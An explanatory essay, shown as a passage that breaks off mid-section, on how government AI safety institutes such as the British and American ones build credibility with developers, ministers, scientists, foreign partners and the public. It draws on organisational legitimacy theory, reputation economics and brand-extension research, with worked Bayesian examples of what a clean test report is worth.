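# How a New Government AI Safety Institute Earns Credibility

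## What AI safety institutes do and whose trust they need

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. Most of these bodies employ scientists and engineers, answer to a ministry, and cannot order companies to do anything. They test models with the permission of developers, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The institutes' official names differ and keep changing. The British AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart has been renamed twice.

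### Evaluations and the work around them

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the original pattern, based on the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced models and no regulatory powers. They were also small and had no role in the budget allocations and political appointments that involve heavy procedure.

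AI safety institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, whether it could supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that a malicious user might exploit, whether it could take sequences of actions on its own in ways that people would find hard to control, and whether users could prompt it to bypass its safeguards. Ideally, testers have pre-deployment access, which is a developer's permission to test a model before its release, so that the developer can fix any faults before the public uses it.

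The depth of access matters as well as its timing. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish black-box access, where testers send requests to a model and read its replies, from white-box access, where they can also inspect its internal workings. They also distinguish between access before and after tuning, the later round of training in which a developer shapes the model's behaviour. Thorough evaluations may need more than the access paying customers get, but the more access a developer gives, the more it has to lose from a leak.

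Araujo and colleagues group the rest of the work under research, standards and cooperation. British researchers, for example, have explored the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The American institute drafted guidance in 2024 on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Cooperation includes joint testing, staff exchanges and an international network. Experts from nine countries and the European Union attended the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

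The three institutes did these things to different degrees. In 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development itself and would draw on its partners' evaluations.

### The institutes in late 2026

Two years later the pattern is still recognisable, with more emphasis on security. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the council mainly had the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models in mind, though ministers have since promised a broader remit. In the United States, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The American institute is now called the Center for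 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The renamed institutes still lack legal power. CAISSI's 2026 guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing is voluntary. When Britain's AI minister announced plans that autumn for stronger protection against AI threats, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

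The European Union's AI Office is the exception. It enforces the Union's AI Act and later took on the role of a safety institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) says the office is not an AI safety institute.

| Body | Start | Parent or host | Legal power over developers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026 |
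| United States: CAISSI | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None; issues voluntary guidance | ExecutiveGov, 2026 |
| Germany: AISI Deutschland | August 2026 | At first, the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency | None | Pralle and colleagues, 2026 |
| European Union: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Can request information and impose sanctions | Variengien and Martinet, 2024 |
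| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute since May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | 2024 | Inria (computing research) and LNE (measurement and testing) | None | Centre for Future Generations, 2024 |

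Other countries were further behind in 2024. Canada had budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars for an institute, South Korea had announced one, and Australia had joined the international network without naming a dedicated body. Debate in India focused as much on AI's potential benefits for health, education and agriculture as on its dangers, and Araujo and colleagues thought a second wave of institutes might also address both.

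### Why a body without powers has to be believed

An AI safety institute without legal powers depends on trust at two points. Before a test, the developer has to trust the institute enough to hand over a model. Afterwards, someone else has to trust the result enough to act on it, whether that is the developer fixing a safeguard, a minister proposing a law or a customer choosing another product. A regulator can compel cooperation even from a company that doesn't respect it. If the AI Office requests information under the AI Act, for example, a developer has to answer even if it doubts the competence of the Office's engineers.

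The British AI Security Institute reports that recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If that is right, governments have less time than they had to prepare for a dangerous capability to spread beyond the companies that first built it. Almost no ministers could rerun the tests, so the finding affects policy only to the extent that they trust the people who produced it.

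However, some of what looks like companies' trust in a government institute may be prudence. Araujo and colleagues suggest that such an institute negotiates from a better position than a private one because companies know the state could turn to stronger measures if they refused.

Being believed does not guarantee access either. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, there were reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The British institute said in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The following month the minister announced that British testing of the latest generation was under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In this account the obstacle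 was another government, and nothing suggests that the developers had come to doubt the British scientists. Legal powers might not have prevented the problem. In June the European Union was still seeking models for cybersecurity tests despite its legislation, and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* found no official word of successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI.

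Some people who design institutes see a lack of power over developers as an advantage. Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups in Germany wanted the new body kept clearly separate from regulators so that developers would cooperate with it, even though two agencies with regulatory duties supply its first staff and facilities. Centre for Future Generations likewise expects the AI Office to have some trouble winning the trust of companies it may penalize. Critics reply that an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to offend them, and that a comfortable voluntary arrangement can weaken support for regulation. Putting technical expertise and enforcement in one agency might also make the rules technically sounder. Even if a lack of power helps an institute win developers' trust, it gives the public no particular reason to believe what the institute reports.

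### Credibility, reputation and legitimacy

Credibility is how much a particular audience believes what an institute reports, so the same institute can be credible to engineers at Google but not at all to a consumer group. Reputation is what an audience believes about an institute's abilities and conduct, based on its past. Legitimacy is the belief that an institute has the right to do its job.

An institute can have legitimacy without a track record. When the German institute opened in August 2026, a decision of the National Security Council gave it a strong claim to legitimacy, but it had no record of its own by which anyone could judge its work. It could draw on the records of its parent agencies, the established public bodies that a government builds a new institute within or out of. A reputation transfer happens when an audience extends its beliefs about an older body to a new one. The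 transfer may be only partial. Trusting the German cybersecurity office to find flaws in software gives someone little reason to trust it to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

Private evaluators may run excellent tests, but developers choose these evaluators, can limit what they see and can stop using them. CSIS sees an advantage in government institutes because they do not have the financial self-interest that has led some to question companies' own safety work. This is a reason to give government institutes the job, but it does not ensure that their tests are accurate.

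Candour is how likely a body is to report an unwelcome finding, and it is different from competence. A report that a model is safe deserves little weight if the testers would have missed the danger or would have found it and kept quiet.

### Five audiences and four beliefs

An institute needs the trust of developers, ministers, scientists, foreign partners and the public. All of them want to know whether it is competent, candid, able to keep secrets and likely to last, but they do not care equally about each quality.

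Developers' first concern is secrecy, because an unreleased model is commercially valuable, and so is knowledge of where its safeguards fail. They also want something in return for cooperating. Some told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits a 2026 request from Bitkom, a German industry association, which asked its government for staff with an international reputation who could test models on an equal footing with the companies that make them.

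For ministers, the point of an institute is early warning. The British institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A minister therefore needs a body competent enough to see trouble coming and candid enough to report it. A private briefing may fully meet that need, but the public cannot attend it. The institute's directors also published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website, where both ministers and the public could read it.

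Scientists judge an institute's competence by its testing methods, which are still unsettled. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute have argued that developers can game some evaluations, and that testing a model by itself reveals too little about its effects where people use it. Agents, the AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, are also hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Scientists can tell whether an institute has dealt with such objections only if they can see how it ran its tests. The institute also has to recruit these scientists, often for less than industry pays, and those who take a pay cut will want to know that it will survive the next election.

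A foreign partner may have to rely on results that it cannot reproduce, as the Japanese institute planned to do, and may send sensitive information in return. It needs the other institute to be competent and discreet, and it needs some assurance that the institute will last before building a testing programme around a shared method. Secure funding is one sign that it will. By 2024 the British institute had funding until 2030, while the American one depended on yearly allocations from Congress.

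The public is least able to check an institute's work, so it depends most on the institute's candour. CSIS compares the institutes with the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests new cars, rates them out of five stars and publishes the results for buyers. An AI safety institute can seldom be so open, because some of what it learns is commercially confidential and some would help attackers. When it withholds findings for the sake of developers or foreign partners, scientists and the public have to take those findings on trust.

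Closeness to ministers has a similar drawback. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters thought this might bring prominence and perhaps money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House would politicise the centre's decisions, and that its findings might be softened in deference to the technology industry. CAISSI had by then stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

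The account of the new reporting line relies on two anonymous former officials and includes no example of an altered finding. It does help distinguish formal independence, which is protection from interference written into law, budget or appointment rules, from actual independence, which is freedom from interference in practice. An informal request to report to the White House can reduce actual independence without changing any of those rules. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding an unwelcome result or has none to report.

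## Theory: how a new public body comes to be believed

A clean report from an AI safety institute reassures readers only as far as they trust the institute's competence and candour. Social scientists have several theories about how a new body earns that trust. A small calculation helps show how much each quality matters.

### What a clean report is worth

The figures in this example are an illustration and describe no real institute. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous. An institute finds a real danger with probability *d*, which stands for its competence, and publishes what it finds with probability *c*, which stands for its candour. It never raises a false alarm, and when it suppresses a finding it issues a clean report instead. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean report:

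0.1(1 − *dc*) / [0.1(1 − *dc*) + 0.9]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If *d* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, the institute finds 80 of the dangerous models and publishes 72 of those findings. The other 28 dangerous models and all 900 safe ones get clean reports. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is therefore 28 in 928, or about 3.0%, compared with 10% before the test.

| Competence (*d*) | Candour (*c*) | Findings published per 100 dangerous models | Chance of danger after a clean report |
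|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 72 | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 24 | 7.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 30 | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 90 | 1.1% |

Better testing adds little to an institute's credibility if its audience expects it to withhold most of what it finds. If the institute publishes only 30% of its findings, replacing good testers with flawless ones lowers the remaining risk from 7.8% to 7.2%. In a candid institute, the same improvement lowers it from 3.0% to 1.1%. The formula depends only on the product of competence and candour, so an institute that finds 30% of dangers and publishes them all is as informative to a reader as one that finds every danger and publishes 30% of them.

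Readers cannot observe either number, so they must use their own estimates. An entirely candid institute may gain nothing from its candor until its audience believes it is candid.

The result also depends on what the institute does when it suppresses a finding. Suppose it withheld its report instead of issuing a false clean one, and always published its genuine clean reports. A missing report would then reveal the danger, and with *d* at 0.8 a clean report would leave a risk of only 2.2%, however often the institute suppressed bad findings. But this works only if outsiders know which models the institute has tested and if it has no innocent reason for silence. In practice institutes often do have one, such as commercial confidentiality. An institute can still make later silence harder to explain away by announcing each test before it knows the result.

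### Why the early years are hard

In *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted in 2000), the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed "as a general rule" that new organisations fail more often than old ones, a pattern he called the liability of newness. His study covered armies and political parties as well as businesses. *New Venture Survival*, a review of later research, explains that people in a new organisation have to learn unfamiliar roles and need time to coordinate their work. Nonprofit Quarterly, which applies the theory to charities, adds that colleagues who are strangers need time to trust one another, and that the organisation has to build stable relationships with outsiders.

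A new AI safety institute is likely to have all these problems. Few people had tested unreleased models for a government before the first institutes opened, so much of the staff has to learn on the job. Engineers from technology companies and officials from ministries may disagree about how much evidence a finding needs. If the theory is right, the institute will make many of its mistakes early, when it has no record of good work to set against them. An older parent agency might supply some of the missing routines and contacts.

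Later researchers agreed that failure rates fall in the long run, but they disagreed about the first months. Some found a "honeymoon", a period of low risk that lasts until a new organisation has used up its initial resources. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, suspected that earlier studies had missed the most fragile cases because they relied on registers of firms that were already established. They used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people just starting to set up a business, and then followed their ventures over time.

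Yang and Aldrich found a much higher early risk of failure among new businesses than previous studies had. Only a few founding conditions reduced that risk. The founders' later actions mattered much more, particularly raising further resources, developing routines and gaining public recognition for the business as a separate organisation. These results held when Yang and Aldrich controlled for financial performance.

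This suggests that a generous launch budget will not help an institute much unless its staff use the time well. However, a public institute is not much like a business start-up. Its survival is at best a rough measure of its credibility, because a government can keep an institute open long after people have stopped believing it and can close one that scientists trust.

Voluntary social service organisations are a somewhat closer comparison, since they also depend on outside approval more than on sales. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) examined whether young organisations of this kind died because they coordinated their work badly or because they lacked legitimacy with outsiders, and found more support for the second explanation. If the same holds for an institute, acceptance by developers and scientists would be more urgent than good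 internal coordination.

Stinchcombe also argued that organisations' initial forms often persist despite efforts to change them, according to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*. An institute that begins as a minister's private advisory unit might keep behaving like one after a new law makes it independent. This is compatible with what Yang and Aldrich found, because an organisation's later efforts may determine whether it survives even if they don't change its basic form.

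### Three kinds of legitimacy

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, divides legitimacy into three kinds according to why an audience grants it. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest. A developer may accept an institute because its testers find faults the company wants to fix before release. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the body is doing the right thing, whether or not the person judging benefits. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, as people come to understand what the body is and eventually take it for granted. Reinecke and Bommel describe this last kind as based on subconscious assumptions, by which people place an organisation in a category they already have.

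Few people ask why their country has a weather service. Its forecasts are sometimes wrong, but people don't reassess the forecasters' competence and honesty each time they decide whether to take an umbrella. If an institute gains this kind of acceptance, called cognitive legitimacy, people can rely on it without making the kind of calculation in the table above.

This is probably the kind that a new AI safety institute lacks most. Comparing its work to the crash-testing of cars may help, since people already know what a crash test is for. Frequent changes of name probably hurt, because people who have just learned what an institute does have to start again. On this view, renaming the British and American institutes set back public understanding of them as well as being an administrative nuisance.

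Efforts to win one kind of legitimacy can damage another. A developer will find an institute more useful if it keeps every fault confidential and gives the company plenty of time to respond. A consumer group that hears of this policy may reasonably conclude that the institute works for the industry.

Suchman also compares two schools of research. Strategic researchers argue that managers can win legitimacy through their own efforts, including their choice of symbols and language. Institutional researchers believe managers have less control, and put more weight on expectations shared across a whole field. A strategist would advise an institute's director to communicate better, while an institutionalist would expect the institute to acquire what respected scientific bodies have, such as an advisory board and peer-reviewed papers, whether or not these improve its tests. An institute could therefore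 appear credible while its evaluations remained poor.

### Four sides of a reputation

Carpenter and Krause (2011), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, which several audiences hold. Carpenter had developed the theory in a 2010 history of the American drug regulator. It divides an agency's reputation into four parts:

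- Performative reputation concerns whether the agency gets its job done.
- Technical reputation concerns whether it has the skill and methods that the job requires.
- Moral reputation concerns whether it is honest and protects the people it is supposed to protect.
- Procedural reputation concerns whether it follows the law and its own rules.

A new institute can acquire a technical reputation much faster than a performative one. If it hires well-known researchers, other scientists may respect its technical ability before it has published anything. It can earn a performative reputation only after it has given a useful warning or helped a developer fix a serious fault. Even then it may have little to show for its work, since nobody can observe a cyber-attack that was prevented.

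Candour belongs mainly to the moral side, which famous recruits do less to establish. In the worked example, hiring them raises the audience's estimate of *d* but may leave its estimate of *c* unchanged, or lower it if the recruits come from the companies whose models they will test.

Because different audiences value different things, an agency sometimes has to decide whom to disappoint. Suppose an institute finds a serious flaw two days before a model's release, but its agreement with the developer gives the company thirty days to comment before the institute publishes anything. If it publishes immediately, the public may admire it for speaking up, but developers will learn that it breaks agreements. If it waits, it keeps its reputation for following procedure, but people may use a dangerous model for about four weeks. A sensible agreement would include an exception for emergencies, but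 a new institute may not have thought to include one.

Carpenter and Krause also examine how reputation relates to autonomy, an agency's freedom to act on its own judgement. The two are connected partly because a politician who overrules a widely respected agency can expect complaints from the people who respect it. A strong reputation can therefore protect an agency even where the law doesn't. But a new institute has the least of this protection when it has to decide whether to publish its first unwelcome finding.

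### Independence as a way to keep a promise

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, asked why elected governments hand powers to bodies they do not directly control. The traditional answer is that politicians lack expertise. Majone found this incomplete, because politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire consultants. Delegation can also save politicians time or spare them blame, but he thought neither motive explained why delegation was once rare in Europe and later became popular.

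His own explanation is that governments need people to believe their promises. One parliament cannot bind the next, so everyone knows a policy may change after an election. A government can sometimes make up for this at home through coercion, but it cannot coerce people abroad. Giving decisions to an independent body makes the government's policy less vulnerable to the next election and therefore more credible.

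Public utilities are the clearest case. A company that has built a waterworks cannot move it, so politicians may be tempted to please voters by holding prices below cost. Companies that foresee this will invest too little. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty American states created commissions to regulate utilities, and Majone cites the view that they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would discourage investment.

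A developer that gives an institute access to an unreleased model is in a slightly similar position. It cannot take back what the testers learn, and it has to trust future ministers not to misuse it.

Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that delegating to gain credibility goes against the usual advice to choose an ally who shares one's goals. A government that wants credibility needs a body that is less likely to change its mind than the government is, and must then give up the chance to influence that body.

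An AI safety institute without regulatory powers has no policy to enforce, so its most important promise is to report bad news. A minister who has praised a company's investment in the country may be tempted to break that promise. The theory therefore predicts that audiences will trust an institute sooner if its director has a fixed term, its budget is secure and it can publish without a minister's consent. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) examines whether the credibility argument fits the powers that Western European governments gave to regulators. That question is related to this prediction, but the paper doesn't test the prediction directly.

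Delegation may only move the problem, since a government that cannot be trusted to keep a policy may not be trusted to leave an independent body alone either. Establishing the body in law gives it some protection, because repealing a law takes time and attracts attention, while a minister can reverse an informal promise with a telephone call. But ministers can also put pressure on a body without repealing anything. Majone mentions the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, who allegedly resigned after a minister pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

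Majone argues that elected politicians can transfer powers to an unelected body but not their own legitimacy. The body has to earn its own, for example by giving reasons for its decisions and submitting to review by the courts. He regards this accountability as compatible with independence from day-to-day political control.

*The New European Agencies* (Majone, 1997) comes closer to the situation of an AI safety institute. It discusses European agencies set up mostly to provide information, with few of a regulator's usual powers. Majone thought they could still be effective, since information can change what people do, but only if people find it credible, which depends crucially on the agency's reputation. He suggested that an agency in an international network has an extra reason to protect its integrity, because politically motivated work would damage its standing with its partners and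 make cooperation harder. Majone (2000) later recommended independent agencies within such networks as a remedy for the growing politicisation of the European Commission.

The same reasoning would support joint testing by AI safety institutes. An official who wanted to soften a result would have to persuade foreign colleagues as well as domestic ones. The protection is weaker if the partners accept each other's findings without checking them.

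### Where the theories disagree

Majone's 1998 argument suggests that a government can help a new institute by giving it legal independence at the start. Carpenter's theory suggests that an institute gains much of its freedom later, by building a reputation that politicians are reluctant to attack. Majone's work on information agencies falls somewhere between the two, since he thought that agencies without coercive powers depended on reputation as well.

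If Stinchcombe was right that organizations tend to keep the form they were founded with, a government that legislates before anyone knows how to test advanced models may fix a poor design in place. If it waits until the institute has a good record, the institute has to publish its first unwelcome findings without legal protection. Legislating early for the budget and the right to publish, while leaving the testing methods to be decided later, might reduce both risks.

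The theories also conflict on how close an institute should be to outsiders. An institute that follows Stinchcombe will try to form stable relationships with them quickly, and Suchman's pragmatic legitimacy gives it a reason to be useful to developers. The credible-commitment argument supports distance, but mainly from the government, so an institute could in principle stay close to developers while remaining independent of ministers. That would do little to reassure someone who thinks developers have the most to hide. Suchman and Carpenter account for this better than Majone does, because they expect audiences to want different things.

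### Publishing an unwelcome result

Any institute can say that it is independent and rigorous, even an insincere or incompetent one. A costly signal is an act that such an institute would lose too much by imitating. Publishing an unwelcome result can be a costly signal, because it may annoy a minister or lead a developer to refuse the institute access to its next model. An institute that cares most about warning people will accept these risks more readily than one that cares most about keeping its access.

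Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the audience thinks the institute is equally likely to be candid, publishing 90% of the dangers it finds, or timid, publishing 30%. Either way, it finds 80% of real dangers. The audience expects it to publish an average of 60% of the dangers it finds, so a clean report leaves a 5.5% chance of danger.

When the institute publishes a damaging finding about one model, its clean reports on other models become more believable. A candid body is three times as likely as a timid one to publish such a finding, so the audience raises its estimate that the institute is candid from 50% to 75%. The next clean report then leaves a risk of 4.3%. A second damaging finding raises the estimate to 90%, and a clean report after that leaves a risk of 3.5%.

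A long run of good news has the opposite effect. After ten clean reports, the audience's estimate that the institute is candid would fall from 50% to 38%, because a candid body would more likely than not have published at least one danger by then. But all ten models may have been safe, so a clean run is not a reason to look for something bad to report. The size of the effect also depends on the assumption that one in ten models is dangerous.

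How much a finding shows about an institute's candour depends on who dislikes it. A report that a foreign rival's model is dangerous may please both the ministry and the domestic developers, so even a timid institute would be happy to publish it. A report about a fault the developer has already fixed also carries relatively little risk for the institute, though it may still be useful. The strongest evidence of candour would be a finding that displeased the people who control the institute's budget or access.

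An institute's willingness to publish bad news is weak evidence of its competence. Suppose it tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. If it correctly flags 80 of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe models, it raises 45 false alarms, and only 64% of its alarms are correct. That share could fall further if the institute published weak evidence to look brave. It can signal competence by describing its methods, where it is safe to do so, in enough detail for other scientists to repeat its tests, since a poor team would risk having its mistakes exposed.

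### What the theories leave untested

Much of the evidence behind these theories is about whether organisations survive. Yang and Aldrich studied businesses, and Singh and colleagues studied social service organisations, but neither study measured whether anyone believed what an organisation reported. Majone's proposal about international networks concerned agencies' motives, and an agency with good motives may still fail to convince people.

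The theories of Suchman and Carpenter are also hard to prove wrong. They identify several things that an audience might value but don't specify how much of one makes up for a lack of another. If scientists trust an institute and the public doesn't, either theory can explain it afterwards. To predict it, someone would first have to find out how much weight each audience gives to skill, honesty and correct procedure.

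The worked example assumes that people revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Real readers may rely on an institute's name or their opinion of the government instead. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) reports that researchers are paying more attention to how individuals judge legitimacy.

An institute's competence is easier to check than its candour. A developer could plant a known fault in a model and see whether the institute finds it. Outsiders have no equivalent test for whether the institute suppresses findings, and may learn of suppressed findings only through a leak or an official inquiry.

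## Theory and market studies: how reputation passes to a newcomer

Outsiders cannot easily check a new institute's candour, so many will judge it by what they know about the organisations connected with it. Economists and marketing researchers have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly in firms, and a few researchers have looked at public agencies.

### Five channels

The easiest way for a new institute to borrow a reputation is to share a name. If it publishes under an older agency's name, readers who know nothing else about it may assume that the agency's usual standards apply. But a ministry can give a respected agency's name to an office whose staff have never worked there.

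Hiring respected staff gives a new institute a more solid basis for credibility. When an experienced tester leaves a university for an institute, people who respected her earlier work have a reason to respect the institute's. But her reputation covers only her own field, and she takes it with her if she resigns.

An institute inside an existing agency can also inherit procedures and legal protections, such as rules for handling trade secrets or a statute that lets scientists publish without a minister's approval. Developers can look up how the agency has applied these rules.

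A respected partner can endorse a newcomer by praising it or by working with it. If an established institute agrees to a joint test with a new one, observers may infer that it first checked the new one's abilities.

A government can, without anyone's permission, copy the structure, job titles and published methods of an institute it admires, such as the British one. People who know the original may then put the new institute in the same category. The skill of the original's staff is much harder to copy.

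A new institute usually gets its name, staff and legal rules from a parent agency, and often gets endorsements and models to imitate from a foreign peer. Inheriting from a parent changes how the institute works, because the same lawyers, managers and security officers may serve both bodies. Borrowing from a peer mostly changes what people think of the institute. It doesn't provide legal protection, since a British statute can't protect a German tester from a German minister. But the institute can choose what it borrows, whereas it inherits the parent's bad reputation along with the good. Scientists and developers are also more likely than voters to have heard of a foreign institute.

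*Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) reviews economic models that explain why it can make sense to judge a firm's new product by an old one. In a model by Cabral, a firm's products tend to be similar in quality, so a good old product is evidence that a new one is good too. In models by Wernerfelt and Choi, a firm won't put a valuable name on a bad product if customers would punish it for doing so. Both arguments can apply to a parent agency that supervises its institute closely, but they are weaker if the agency and the institute share little more than a name.

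### When a name changes hands

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its record. Owners know how good they are at their work, but customers don't. Tadelis showed that if customers cannot see when a firm changes hands, names will always be bought and sold.

A simplified example with invented numbers helps explain why customers must not notice the sale. Suppose half of all owners are good and satisfy their customers 90% of the time, while the other half satisfy theirs 50% of the time. After one success, the chance that a firm has a good owner rises from 50% to 64%. Now suppose a fifth of firms secretly change hands each year, and the buyers are no better than average. Allowing for a possible sale lowers customers' estimate only to 61%, so the name is still worth paying for. If they saw the sale, their estimate would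 fall to 50%, the same as for a firm with a new name, and nobody would pay extra for the old one.

Tadelis also found that no equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, exists in which only good owners buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz explain that a bad owner can get a good reputation only by buying one, whereas a good owner can build one by doing good work. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, from *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2000), competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation and improve it. Inept firms do better by buying an excellent one and running it down, or by buying a poor one. Filipovich (2000) showed that in some economies trade in names does not improve what buyers get and can make it worse.

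A government chooses which agency hosts its institute, although it does not buy the institute a name. A government that wants a showpiece has at least as much reason to pick a prestigious host as one that wants honest tests, so choosing a famous parent agency is not a credible signal of good intentions.

Tadelis's mechanism can't do much for an institute at its launch, because the launch is public and everyone knows the staff are new. It may matter more later. If the best testers leave, or if officials start taking informal instructions from a political office, the institute keeps its name, and outsiders may go on trusting it because they don't know it has changed.

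Hakenes and Peitz asked whether a reputation can survive a sale that customers see. Their example is the German doctor's practice, where patients notice when a new doctor takes over. Privately insured patients are the most profitable and the most likely to go elsewhere. A good new doctor can expect to keep these patients for years, while a bad one will lose many of them after the first treatment, so the good doctor will pay more for the practice. Patients who expect this have a reason to stay. In the model, good doctors buy from good doctors and the practice keeps its reputation. In reality, some patients still leave. Hakenes and Peitz cite a guide for doctors that says an average of 30% of privately insured patients switch when a practice changes hands.

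This is more encouraging for a new institute, whose audiences also know it is new. But the model depends on newcomers competing for the practice at a price only good ones think worth paying, whereas a minister normally assigns an institute to an agency by decree. The closest equivalent might be an agency head who could refuse to host the institute, or a well-known scientist who turns down a safer job to run it. Either would have less reason to accept if they expected the institute's work to be poor.

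Hakenes and Peitz add that in consulting and investment banking, reputation more often passes gradually. An institute could imitate this by having experienced staff from the parent agency sign its first reports with the new recruits, then withdrawing the experienced staff over several years.

### The fit between old work and new

A brand extension is a new product sold under an established brand name. Aaker and Keller (1990), in *Consumer Evaluations of Brand Extensions*, asked consumers about eighteen proposed extensions of six brands, including McDonald's, Crest and Häagen-Dazs (*Brand Extensions*, MIT Sloan Management Review). Consumers who thought highly of the original brand also thought more highly of the new product, but only when they saw a fit between the two kinds of product. Consumers also preferred extensions that did not seem too easy to make.

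Results varied across replications. In *Do we really know how consumers evaluate brand extensions?*, Bottomley and Holden combined the original data with data from seven replications around the world and called for revising the accepted account. A later paper, *Empirical Generalizations From Brand Extension Research: How Sure Are We?*, re-examined their conclusions.

Much more evidence is now available. *Turning Brand Extensions into Success Stories* (Peng, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier studies. It covered 124 papers from 1990 to 2020, with 43,849 cases (Bijmolt, 2023, *Meta-Analysis in Marketing*). The probability of a more favourable response to the extension is 60.6% when the parent brand is stronger and 61.4% when the fit is better. Both figures would be 50% if neither factor made a difference, so the effects are real but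 modest. Each factor strengthens the other's effect, and a strong brand still helps a little when the fit is poor.

However, Peng and colleagues also report that only 30% of brand extensions in American packaged consumer goods survive their first two years, about the same share as for products with new brand names. A familiar name may persuade people to try a product without helping it survive. The comparison is rough because companies may use established and new names for different kinds of products.

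The University of Alberta's *Dimensions of brand-extension fit* lists six kinds of fit: features, function, resources, occasions of use, market and image. It warns that studies that measure only some of these exaggerate the importance of the ones they include. Peng and colleagues found that similar features and image help an extension more than similar occasions of use do.

These distinctions help explain why trust in a cybersecurity agency should carry over more to an institute's hacking tests than to its tests for biological dangers. Only the hacking tests share features with the agency's usual work, although its image as a guardian of secrets might help with both. The American institute sits inside a measurement agency, so for every subject it tests, the same question arises of how far trust in the parent agency carries over.

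A second experiment by Aaker and Keller suggests what an institute could do where the fit is poor. They found that describing the new product's own attributes countered consumers' doubts more effectively than reminding them of the original brand's good qualities. An institute that tests for biological dangers would do better to explain who its biologists are and how they work than to remind people of its parent's success against hackers.

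A parent that covers a very broad range may lend a newcomer a general reputation rather than a specific one. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, names such as General Electric cover so many products that they have few specific associations left, but they still give buyers a sense of quality and a feeling that the company will last. If a large public agency has the same effect, it might reassure foreign partners that the institute will outlive the current government, even if it does nothing to convince them that the institute's tests are good.

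### Endorsement by a partner

Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, studied 301 young biotechnology firms backed by venture capital. The firms' products were often years from completion, and investors could hardly judge the firms' quality. The researchers recorded how soon each firm went public. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, 121 did so, and the researchers also recorded the market value of those firms.

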